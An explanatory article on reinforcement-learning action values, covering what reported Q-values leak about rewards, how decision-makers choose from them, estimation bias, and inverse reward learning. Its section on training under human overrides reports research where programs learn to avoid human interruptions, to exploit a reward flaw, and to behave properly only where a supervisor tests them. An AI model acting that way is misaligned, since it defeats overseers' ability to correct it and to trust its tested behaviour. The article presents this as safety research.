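# Information Leakage from Reported Action Values in Reinforcement Learning

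## What does a model report when it reports action values?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. When the program acts, its surroundings change in response, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward over time. Engineers have used this method for game-playing programs, recommendation systems, robots and language models.

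Along with a decision, many of these programs forecast the total reward that would follow each available action. Researchers call this forecast an action value, or Q-value. A program that only advises can report all of these values and leave the choice to an outside decision-maker, which may be a person or another program. The full list is more useful than a single recommendation because it shows how close the second-best action came. It also carries more information about where the values came from, some of which the program's owner, or the people whose records were used to train it, may have wanted to keep private.

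### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, builds most of the subject from it. A state describes the situation completely enough that knowing earlier states would not improve a forecast of what comes next. In each state, the model takes an action. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and so defines what training drives the model to achieve. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

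Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step from now and 8.1 two steps from now. The total discounted reward is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and it stays finite even in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

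The state value Vπ(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s under a stated policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s now and following π afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better (positive) or worse (negative) the action is than the policy's own choice. If the policy mixes several actions, their advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average to zero.

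The same definitions apply in current language-model training. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the only reward arrives when the response is complete. Because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and there is no reward along the way and no discounting, the action value of a token equals the state value of the text with that token added.

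### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a delivery robot is in a hall with a parcel, which it can take to a laboratory (Lab) or a loading dock (Dock). Going to the Lab gives a reward of −2 because of a penalty for using a certain corridor, and the people who read the robot's output do not know that this penalty exists. Going to the Dock gives a reward of 0. In either room, the robot can deliver the parcel, which ends the task and gives a reward of 10 in the Lab or 6 in the Dock, or it can wait there for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

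The values are easiest to find by working backwards from the end. Nothing follows a delivery, so its action value is its reward, which is 10 in the Lab and 6 in the Dock. A robot that waits one step in the Lab and then delivers gets the same 10 one step later, so waiting there has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Likewise, waiting in the Dock has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. From the Hall, "to Lab" has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and "to Dock" has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

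| State | Action | Reward now | What follows | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | to Lab | −2 | Lab | 7 | 0 |
| Hall | to Dock | 0 | Dock | 5.4 | −1.6 |
| Lab | Deliver | 10 | end | 10 | 0 |
| Lab | Wait | 0 | Lab | 9 | −1 |
| Dock | Deliver | 6 | end | 6 | 0 |
| Dock | Wait | 0 | Dock | 5.4 | −0.6 |

The best policy goes to the Lab and delivers at once. Its state values are 7 in the Hall, 10 in the Lab and 6 in the Dock.

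The best action in this table depends on the discount factor. From the Hall, the Lab has a higher value than the Dock only if −2 + 10γ exceeds 6γ, which requires γ to be above 0.5. With the same rewards and a γ below 0.5, the robot would avoid the corridor. With γ equal to 1, waiting in the Lab has the same value as delivering there, because the 10 points are not discounted for arriving later, so a robot choosing by these values has no reason to hurry. Murphy makes the same point with a robot in a row of cells, where a step towards the goal and a step away from it can have identical values if there is no discounting.

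### The Bellman equation

Each step of that calculation used the Bellman equation, in which an action value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The equation has two forms, based on different assumptions about later choices.

For a fixed policy π, the later choices are whatever π makes:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vπ(s′)

where R is the reward function, P stands for the dynamics, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and Vπ(s′) is the average of the action values in s′, weighted by how often π takes each action. In the optimal form, every later choice is the best one available:

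Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q∗(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ open in s′.

The two can give quite different numbers for the same action. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every decision. The value v of being in the Lab then satisfies v = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9v, which gives about 9.09. From the Hall, the action value of "to Lab" falls from 7 to about 6.18 and that of "to Dock" falls from 5.4 to about 4.91, even though the building and the rewards are the same. To draw conclusions from a reported 6.18, a reader has to know or guess which policy it is based on.

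Murphy notes that the optimal values are the only solution to the Bellman optimality equation. Several policies may be optimal, but they all share the same values. Apart from estimation error, then, the reward function, dynamics and discount factor fully determine the optimal values. The values can leak information basically because they are calculated from these inputs, so someone who sees them can try to reverse part of the calculation.

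### Where the numbers come from in practice

The designers of a real system seldom know the dynamics well enough to solve the equation directly. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, estimates the optimal action values from experience instead. It keeps a running estimate for every state and action, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the Bellman equation would predict:

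new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the observed reward, s′ is the observed next state, and η is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes.

The robot starts with all its estimates at zero and a learning rate of one half. On its first trip to the Lab, the corridor penalty lowers "to Lab" to −1, and the delivery then raises "Deliver" in the Lab to 5. On the second trip, the robot uses that 5 to update its estimate in the Hall, so "to Lab" rises to 0.75, and "Deliver" then rises to 7.5. After many trips, the two estimates settle near 7 and 10. Because a reward affects earlier estimates only one step further back per visit, the robot would have recommended the Dock after a single trip, when "to Lab" was at −1 and the estimate for the Dock was still zero.

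Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the program keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, tries every pair infinitely often, and reduces the learning rate on a suitable schedule. It does not matter who chose the actions. Murphy points out that the method can learn from older versions of the program or from the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning, and such logs may well be records of people. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the updates can even diverge. The values that a deployed model reports are approximations that satisfy the Bellman equation only roughly.

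Many systems also have separate parts for choosing actions (the actor) and estimating values (the critic). The action values may then exist only inside the critic, and a designer has to decide to expose them.

One variant needs its own name because it turns up often in the theory. Some models earn an extra reward for keeping their choices random, which helps them to go on exploring. Their action values are called soft action values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the equation, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

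Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s′, a′))

β sets how strongly the model favours high-value actions over random ones. When β is 1 and there is no further bonus after the task ends, the soft value of waiting in the Lab is about 9.39, compared with an ordinary value of 9. The difference is the expected bonus for choosing the next action partly at random.

### Go programs as advisers

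The most familiar model that scores every option for a person is probably a program for the board game Go. According to *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), open-source engines stronger than any human player have been widely available since 2017, along with interactive displays for learning from their choices. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player, regularly uses them to practice and review games.

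AutoGo, one such program, has a teacher mode that overlays its analysis on the board. For each of the top moves, it can show the probability of winning after that move, refined by a search through possible continuations. This probability is an action value if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no intermediate rewards and no discounting, because the expected total reward is then the chance of winning. AutoGo can also show the win probability that its value network, the critic, estimates before any search, and the probability that its policy network gives to each move. The win probabilities with and without search can differ for the same move because they are calculated differently, even though they have the same definition. AutoGo excludes games from its leaderboard if a player switched on teacher mode.

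Other software reports several kinds of number at once. For each move, *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a package documented on docs.rs that calls the Go engine KataGo, returns a win rate, an estimated lead in points, the policy's prior probability and a separate figure called utility.

A win rate in Go reveals nothing secret about what counts as winning, because everybody knows the rules. The robot's corridor penalty and the rewards in most commercial systems are not public, so reported action values can reveal something about them.

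### Four levels of disclosure

A designer can share a model's advice at different levels, listed below from least to most. The probabilities come from a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its advantage, with β again equal to 1.

| What the outside decision-maker sees | Hall | Lab | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | to Lab | Deliver | Deliver |
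| Ranking | to Lab, to Dock | Deliver, Wait | Deliver, Wait |
| Advantages | 0, −1.6 | 0, −1 | 0, −0.6 |
| or probabilities | 83%, 17% | 73%, 27% | 65%, 35% |
| Full action values | 7, 5.4 | 10, 9 | 6, 5.4 |

When there are only two actions, ranking them reveals nothing beyond which one was chosen, but a ranking of a hundred legal moves in a Go position reveals much more. Advantages also reveal the sizes of the gaps between the actions' values, but not their overall level. A reader who sees advantages of 0 and −1.6 in the Hall cannot tell whether the robot expects to earn 7 points or 700. The full action values also reveal this level.

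Skalse and colleagues give this order a formal basis by proving that an object computed from another cannot narrow down the reward function any further than the original does. Anyone who has the optimal action values can subtract the largest value in each state to get the advantages, sort the advantages to get the ranking, and take the top-ranked action as the recommendation. Reversing these steps requires additional information.

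Advantages and probabilities share a level because, as Skalse and colleagues show, a Boltzmann policy with a known β leaves exactly as much doubt about the reward function as the advantages do. In the robot example, the natural logarithm of 83/17 is about 1.6, which is the advantage gap. How much can be learned from the probabilities depends heavily on how the policy computes them from the values. Murphy compares the Boltzmann rule with one that takes the apparently best action except for a random choice 10% of the time. For two actions with estimated rewards of 4 and 6, the Boltzmann probabilities are 12% and 88%; for 4.9 and 5.1, they are 45% and 55%. The other rule gives 5% and 95% in both cases, so a reader can tell which action has the higher estimate but not by how much.

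A designer who releases only the chosen action may therefore reveal more than that action. If a Boltzmann policy draws the action at random, someone who watches it choose in the Hall a thousand times can estimate the 83% and, from that, the gap of 1.6. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when a person compares two stretches of behaviour. Perfectly consistent answers reveal only which option is better, while answers with Boltzmann-distributed mistakes also reveal by how much, because mistakes become more common as the two options get closer in value. The noise therefore adds information, at least when data is unlimited and the noise has exactly this form.

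### One state or any state

The level of disclosure determines how much information the model reveals per state. The number of states the outside decision-maker sees matters just as much.

A person who sees only the report from the Hall has two numbers. The 7 for "to Lab" fits a penalty of 2 followed by a room worth 10, but it fits equally well with no penalty followed by a room worth about 7.8. If the person can also ask for the values in the Lab, they see the 10 and can rule out the second explanation. Someone watching a Go broadcast with win rates on the screen is in roughly the same situation as the person who sees only the Hall report, since the broadcast covers only the positions that arise in that game. A player with the engine on a home computer can set up any position and use the last answer to choose the next one.

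Wang and Hegde (2019) start from the second situation in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*. They warn that repeated querying of a released value function can expose the historical records behind a recommendation system's rewards. They also criticise an earlier method that protected values along a fixed set of recorded paths, because its guarantee fails as soon as someone queries a new state. The ordinary user of an advisory system falls between the two situations, since they cannot pick the states but accumulate reports over months of use. How quickly they get closer to the second situation depends on how varied the cases are.

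### What may leak

Wang and Hegde list three things that a learned value function can reveal: the reward function, which in their setting reflects users' preferences and the criteria behind their decisions; the states that the program visited in training, which may include a user's age, gender or occupation; and the dynamics. They consider the reward function the most exposed and the most valuable. A model that advises on live cases can also reveal a fourth thing, private facts about the case it is advising on.

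All four have a counterpart in the robot's numbers. The gap between the Hall's 7 and the Lab's discounted 9 would expose the corridor penalty, which is part of the reward function. The dynamics show in the Hall's 5.4 for "to Dock", which is 0.9 times the best value in the Dock and so hints at where that action leads. The training data show most clearly before training is complete. A reader who knows that the estimates began at zero with a learning rate of one half can tell from values for "Deliver" of 7.5 in the Lab and 0 in the Dock that the robot has delivered to the Lab twice and to the Dock never.

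To illustrate the last of the four, suppose the penalty applies only on days when a patient is asleep in a room off the corridor. The robot's sensors detect this, but the person reading its output has no other way of knowing. "To Lab" then has a value of 7 on those days and 9 on the rest. The robot recommends the Lab either way, so the reader could not have learned anything about the patient from the recommendation alone.

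## How does an outside decision-maker choose from reported values?

The simplest way to use a report is to take the action with the highest value, which researchers call the greedy rule. In the Hall, the delivery robot reports 7 for "to Lab" and 5.4 for "to Dock", so the outside decision-maker sends it to the Lab. If the reported values are the exact optimal values and the decision-maker follows the rule at every later step, no other way of choosing earns more on average.

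Some decision-makers add randomness, usually to keep testing actions that look second-best. One way to do this is the softmax rule, which is the Boltzmann policy with a temperature T in place of 1/β. The robot's 83% chance of leaving the Hall for the Lab is for T = 1. It rises to 96% at T = 0.5 and falls to 60% at T = 4.

A law, a safety rule or a closed door often rules out some actions. The decision-maker then takes the action with the highest value among the rest. Designers of game-playing programs do this routinely, as Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. When the policy chooses at random, the decision-maker can instead divide each permitted action's probability by the total for all permitted actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) give this formula in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*.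 If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a ban on the first leaves the others with 60% and 40%.

Removing forbidden actions one step at a time can lead to very bad choices. Suppose that nobody may deliver in the Lab today. Going to the Lab is still allowed, and the robot still reports 7 for it, because it calculated that value assuming it would deliver there. A chooser who trusts the 7 incurs the corridor penalty and can then only wait, for a total of −2. To get values that respect the ban, someone has to solve the Bellman equation again with the maximum taken over permitted actions only.

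### A value assumes what happens next

The same problem arises without any ban. The 7 for "to Lab" is correct if the chooser delivers as soon as the robot arrives. If the chooser waits once in the Lab before delivering, the return is −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1. If the chooser waits twice, it is −2 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 5.29, and "to Dock" would have been better at 5.4.

The order changes only because the delay is confined to the Lab. A chooser who waits two steps in whichever room they reach gets about 4.37 from the Dock and should still pick the Lab. So a chooser who knows they will deviate from the model's policy also needs to know where they will deviate.

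It is normal for people to depart from a model's recommendations. In the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, and that clinician and model jointly determine the policy patients actually experience. An action value calculated for the model's policy alone describes a course of treatment that the patient may never get.

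### Picking from near-equal actions

Many decisions have several good options. Two doses of a drug, for example, may keep a patient alive equally well while one has much worse side effects. Medical models usually learn from a single reward, survival, which doesn't include side effects. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a set-valued policy, which returns a set of actions with nearly equal values in each state. The clinician or patient chooses from the set based on factors the reward leaves out.

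One way to build the sets is to keep every action whose optimal value is within some percentage of the best. Tang and colleagues reject this method because optimal values are calculated as if all later choices will be optimal, while the set allows people to make other choices. With a margin of 15%, for example, the cut-off in the Lab is 8.5, so the set contains both "Deliver" and "Wait", which has a value of 9. A person who waits sees the same two values again and may wait again. Each choice is within the margin, but someone who always waits earns nothing.

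Tang and colleagues instead value a set by the worst choices a person could make from it, now and later. An action belongs in the set if taking it, then making the worst allowed choices, still gives a value within the margin of the optimal state value. If the task has loops, there may still be no set that satisfies this rule. If the Lab's set contains only "Deliver", then waiting once is worth 9, so "Wait" qualifies. But once "Wait" is in the set, the worst case is to wait forever, which is worth 0, so "Wait" no longer qualifies. Tang and colleagues prove that exactly one set satisfies the rule if rewards are never negative and the task can never be in the same state twice. They also give a more cautious rule, which assumes that later choices lose as much value as the margin allows. It gives waiting a value of 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 and keeps only "Deliver".

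The clinical test used the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the model chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. With a 5% margin, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment. Two statistical methods estimated the value of picking from the recommended treatments at 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the model's single best policy and 73.1 for the clinicians' actual treatment. These values were calculated from old records, and no patient received treatment this way.

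The more recent *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) gives a stricter guarantee. Its sets of blood-pressure treatments limit the loss from any sequence of picks, under every plausible forecast of a patient's blood pressure and cholesterol. The limit was 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days of full health. Within that limit, the sets offered alternatives to 93.6% of roughly 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment, and the worst picks lost an average of 0.0067 life-years. When Song and Marrero ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, the sets met the limit for only 0.2%. This too is a modelling study, but it suggests that near-equal values in one list of estimates give weak protection to someone who will choose many times.

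Losses cannot build up in a one-off decision, and the harder question is how the person will choose. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) keeps every treatment that the data cannot confidently rule out as the best, then scores the set under an explicit model of the clinician's choice. One model assumes the clinician picks at random, which gives a lower limit on the set's true value as long as clinicians do better than chance. Another assumes the clinician picks each treatment in proportion to how often clinicians have chosen it for similar patients.

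The best evidence that action sets help people comes from a game in which Straitouri and colleagues had 1,600 participants fight simulated wildfires. Their system rescaled an AI agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, gave every action except the best a small random boost, and let the player choose only among actions within a margin of the best. With a well-chosen margin, players scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the agent. The gain over the agent is small, but it means the players contributed something the agent lacked.

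### What errors in the values can cost

So far the reported values have been exact, which trained models rarely achieve. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a ceiling on the damage. If every reported value is within e of the true optimal value, a greedy chooser loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward. To see why, suppose that a worse action overtakes the best one. At most, its value is e too high and the best action's is e too low, so the choice gives up no more than 2e. The next choice can give up another 2e, discounted once, and the sum 2e + γ2e + γ²2e + … comes to 2e/(1 − γ).

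At a discount factor of 0.9, the ceiling on the loss is 20 times the error. At 0.99 it is 200 times, so an error of half a point could cause a loss of up to 100 points.

The loss can reach this bound. Suppose the robot reports 9.5 for both actions in the Lab, which is half a point too low for "Deliver" and half a point too high for "Wait". A chooser who breaks the tie by waiting will wait at every step and lose all 10 points, which is 2 × 0.5 / 0.1. If the errors were all below 0.3, half the smallest gap between actions in any of the three rooms, every choice would be correct and the loss would be zero, although the bound would still allow a loss of nearly 6.

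A similar bound applies to someone who accepts any action whose reported value is within m points of the highest. They lose at most 2e + m per step, or (2e + m)/(1 − γ) in total. Even with perfect values, a margin of one point allows a total loss of 10, as in the earlier example of the person who waits in the Lab forever.

Singh and Yee caution that nobody can measure e directly without knowing the optimal values, although one can bound it by checking how badly the reported values violate the Bellman equation. They also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail completely. If the discount factor is low and the goal is far away, reaching it and never reaching it may have almost the same value.

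### Training under human overrides

A person may also overrule the model while it is still learning, and the effect on its values depends on the learning method. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. Its owners would not want it to learn from these interruptions to avoid going outside.

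Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest value available in the next state, regardless of which action follows. A related method, SARSA, uses the value of the action actually taken next, even if a person imposed it. Suppose a supervisor in the Lab makes the delivery robot wait four times out of five. Q-learning still gives 10 for "Deliver" and 7 for "to Lab". Under SARSA, the value v of being in the Lab satisfies v = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9v, which gives about 7.14. "To Lab" falls to about 4.43, and the robot starts to recommend the Dock, where nobody interferes.

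Orseau and Armstrong prove in general that Q-learning comes to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, while SARSA can learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it. The proof assumes that interruptions leave the program enough chances to try every action. To stop learning this avoidance, SARSA only needs to update with the action the program would have chosen itself. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to other ways of changing a program's actions and show that the modified SARSA settles on the same values as Q-learning.

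Langlois and Everitt also ran an experiment in which a program could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. In reality, exploiting the flaw gave a reward of 3, and doing the task properly gave 2. Whenever the program entered reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the program to abort, with a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning learned to choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary SARSA chose the simulation, where nobody intervened. A third method, which searches for whole policies that earn a high total reward, behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably the most desirable of these because it makes the fault in the reward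 obvious.

An outside decision-maker needs to know how the model learned. If the supervisor will keep making the robot wait, 4.43 is the accurate forecast and 7 is far too high. If the overrides stop after training, 7 is accurate and 4.43 is far too low. A reader who knows the rewards and the discount factor can also work out from the SARSA value, 4.43, that the supervisor made the robot wait four times out of five.

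### Why reported values tend to be too high

Errors that average out to zero can still push values upwards. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the maximum in the Q-learning update. When several estimates are noisy, the highest is often the one with the luckiest error. If n actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −e and e, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

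e × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With errors of up to half a point, this bias is 0.17 for two actions and 0.46 for the 25 treatments in the sepsis study. Q-learning then uses the inflated maximum to update the previous state, whose own maximum may add more bias. In one of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no correct value could exceed 1. The bias disappears when one action is clearly best. In the Lab, errors of up to half a point could never lift "Wait" above "Deliver", so the maximum would have no bias.

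Modern neural networks have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports substantial overestimation in some Atari video games and shows that any source of inaccuracy in the estimates can cause it. The remedy is to use one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it, so that an overestimate in the first set does not inflate the value taken from the second. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the widely used version of this remedy, Double DQN, removes only part of the bias.

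If every value in a state is too high by the same amount, the error doesn't matter to a chooser, because the order and the gaps stay the same. Uneven errors are more dangerous. An action that the model has rarely tried usually has a noisier estimate, so it is more likely to reach the top by luck. Even if each reported value is right on average, the one a greedy chooser selects will tend to be too high, because picking the highest value favors overestimates.

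### Values learned from other people's choices

Models that learn from records of human decisions are subject to another bias, which, unlike noise, does not shrink as data accumulates. Suppose a parcel delivered to the Lab is worth 12 if a scientist is there to receive it and 8 if the room is empty. Each happens half the time, so the average is still 10. The robot learns from the logs of human porters, who disliked interrupting anyone and delivered only when the room was empty. The logs don't record whether anyone was there. Lab deliveries in the logs earn 8 on average, so the robot values "to Lab" at −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2 and recommends the Dock. More entries from the same porters would not correct this value.

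Statisticians call this confounding. Zhao considers it the core difficulty in learning how to treat patients from intensive-care records, because the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture. Keeping a model close to what clinicians have tried before does not remove confounding. Agreement among several statistical estimates is not reassuring either, since they may all rely on the same assumption.

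One result in the sepsis study may be an example. Tang and colleagues found that in some states, very high doses of both fluid and blood-pressure drugs counted as near-equal to giving neither. They suggest that these patients were so ill that neither course made much difference. Confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave the highest doses to people who were sicker than their recorded state implied. Tang and colleagues allowed only treatments that appeared at least five times in a given state, which guards against estimates based on very little data but not against confounding.

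Better recorded data would help, as would experiments that randomize the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sets out conditions under which a program can learn from confounded records if someone supplies a correct causal diagram.

### How much a single choice needs

Most of these rules use only part of the report. A greedy chooser needs only the name of the best action. Someone who rules out forbidden actions needs the full ranking, in case the top action is forbidden. Softmax requires the gaps between values, and a percentage margin also requires their overall level, because a shortfall of 1.6 is 23% of 7 but only 0.2% of 700. In these last two cases, the system can apply the rule internally and release only the result. In the wildfire study by Straitouri and colleagues, players saw which burning tiles they could choose but not the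 agent's values.

People sometimes use differences between values. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), researchers showed critical-care clinicians several kinds of AI information about sepsis patients. One screen recommended a treatment, and another showed only how often doctors had chosen each treatment in similar cases. Advice on routine decisions, such as whether to give fluids for low blood pressure, often irritated the clinicians. When they saw several options as open, differences in risk between treatment plans helped them compare the plans. A patient who would accept slightly worse odds to avoid a particular drug also needs to know the difference in odds. In the robot example, this difference corresponds to the gap of 1.6, which is enough to decide without knowing the 7 or the 5.4.

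## What do action values reveal about the reward function?

Anyone who has a model's action values can rearrange the Bellman equation to get the reward back:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action may lead to. If the values are optimal, the value of the next state is the highest action value in that state, which a reader can read directly from the report.

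For the delivery robot, with its discount factor of 0.9, the whole calculation takes six subtractions.

| Move | Reported value | Discounted value of what follows | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, to Lab | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Hall, to Dock | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Lab, Deliver | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lab, Wait | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Dock, Deliver | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Dock, Wait | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |

The −2 is the hidden corridor penalty. The robot goes to the Lab with or without this penalty, so even someone who saw the recommendation and knew every other reward could conclude only that the penalty is below 3.6.

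The answer is also unique if rewards depend only on the state and the action. For a fixed policy, dynamics and discount factor, each reward function then corresponds to exactly one table of action values, and vice versa. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states the underlying result for a fixed policy and any discount factor below 1. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove the same one-to-one match for soft action values in *IQ-Learn*. Their field, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour, and several of its methods first estimate action values and then subtract as above.

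### Which policy do the values assume?

The formula needs the right V(s′), which depends on the policy assumed for later decisions. For example, the robot that tosses a fair coin at every decision reports 6.18 for "to Lab". Its values in the Lab are 10 for "Deliver" and 8.18 for "Wait", which average 9.09. Subtracting 0.9 × 9.09 from 6.18 gives the correct reward of −2. A reader who mistakes these for optimal values subtracts 0.9 × 10 instead and gets −2.82. The same mistake gives a reward of −0.82 for waiting in the Lab, when the actual reward is 0.

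Soft action values cause the opposite error. With β = 1, the soft values of "to Lab" and of waiting in the Lab are about 7.39 and 9.39. If a reader uses the ordinary maximum instead of the smoothed one, the penalty seems to shrink to 1.61 and waiting seems to earn a bonus of 0.39.

Nobody can detect such a mistake from the values alone, because the formula with the maximum turns any table of values into a reward function for which that table would be optimal. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) faces this problem when it replaces a learned reward function with learned action values. To ensure that the values belong to the best policy, it needs the optimal form of the equation, which it describes as often infeasible to compute. Garg and colleagues can calculate the smoothed maximum exactly only when the actions form a finite list. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies,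 they use an approximate policy.

The problem is harder for researchers who study human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model will ever fully capture how people's preferences lead to their actions, so any assumed link between the two will contain some error. For a trained model, the designers chose the equation that links reward to values, and a reader may be able to look it up.

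### What action values leave open

So far each reward has depended only on the state and the action. If a reward also depends on the next state, the action values determine only its average for each state and action. Suppose the robot finds the Lab's lights on half the time, and this affects nothing except possibly the reward for the trip. The reward could be −2 on every trip, or −4 when the lights are on and 0 when they are off. Both average −2, so both give "to Lab" a value of 7.

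Skalse and colleagues prove that, given the dynamics and the discount factor, action values determine the reward function up to how each action's average reward is spread over the possible next states. The result holds for optimal values, soft values and the values of any known policy. The proof is basically the rearranged Bellman equation. It shows that the values and the actions' average rewards determine each other, so a change to the reward function preserves the values exactly when it preserves every average. Rewards for transitions that can't happen can also vary freely, since they aren't part of any average.

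The remaining uncertainty matters only if something in the building changes. If someone leaves the Lab's lights on permanently, the first version still gives "to Lab" a value of 7, but the second gives it −4 + 9 = 5, which makes the Dock the better choice at 5.4. Skalse and colleagues show that this effect can be arbitrarily large. If an action's dynamics change, then for any number, some reward function fits all the old values and gives the action that number as its average reward under the new dynamics. Predicting what the model would pursue elsewhere therefore requires either assuming that rewards don't depend on the next state or finding other evidence.

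Knowing the total reward of each completed run would help. A log of totals would show whether trips with the lights on score 4 points lower than trips with them off, but not when in the run the reward arrived. Because action values and totals leave out different information, someone who has both can narrow down the reward function further than with either one.

### What advantages leave open

Advantages hide the level of the values in each state, and this opens a much larger gap. To see how large, assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for the end of the task, and change every reward as follows:

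new R(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this potential shaping. The change adds an amount when the model enters a state and subtracts it when the model leaves. Over a whole run, these amounts cancel, leaving only the −Φ(s) of the starting state. All action values in a given state therefore shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

Setting Φ to 2.22 in the Lab and 0 elsewhere removes the corridor penalty, as does setting it to −2 in the Hall and 0 elsewhere.

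| Move | True reward | Less valuable Lab | Bonus for the Dock | Advantage under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, to Lab | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, to Dock | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Lab, Deliver | 10 | 7.78 | 10 | 0 |
| Lab, Wait | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | −1 |
| Dock, Deliver | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dock, Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

A reader can tell these three robots apart from their full action values, but not from their advantages alone. The first loses 2 points for using the corridor, the second gets a smaller reward for delivering to the Lab, and the third earns a bonus for heading to the Dock. For the second robot, "Deliver" in the Lab has a value of 7.78 instead of 10, and for the third, the Hall's values are 9 and 7.4 instead of 7 and 5.4.

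Skalse and colleagues prove that advantages determine the reward function up to potential shaping and the redistribution of rewards over next states. The same is true of the action probabilities of a Boltzmann policy with a known β, and of the policy of an agent that earns an extra reward for randomness.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a matching result for the last kind of policy, with rewards that depend only on the state and action. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. For example, the robot has three states with two actions each, so there are six rewards to find. Its action probabilities supply only one independent number per state, because each pair must add up to 100%. That leaves three numbers missing, one per state, whereas the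 full action values supply all six.

This casts doubt on a claim in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), which derives a formula for the reward from the probabilities of a Boltzmann policy and describes the result as the true reward function. The formula does give a reward function that reproduces the probabilities exactly, but so do all three columns above. Identifying the true one would require something else to fix the level of each state.

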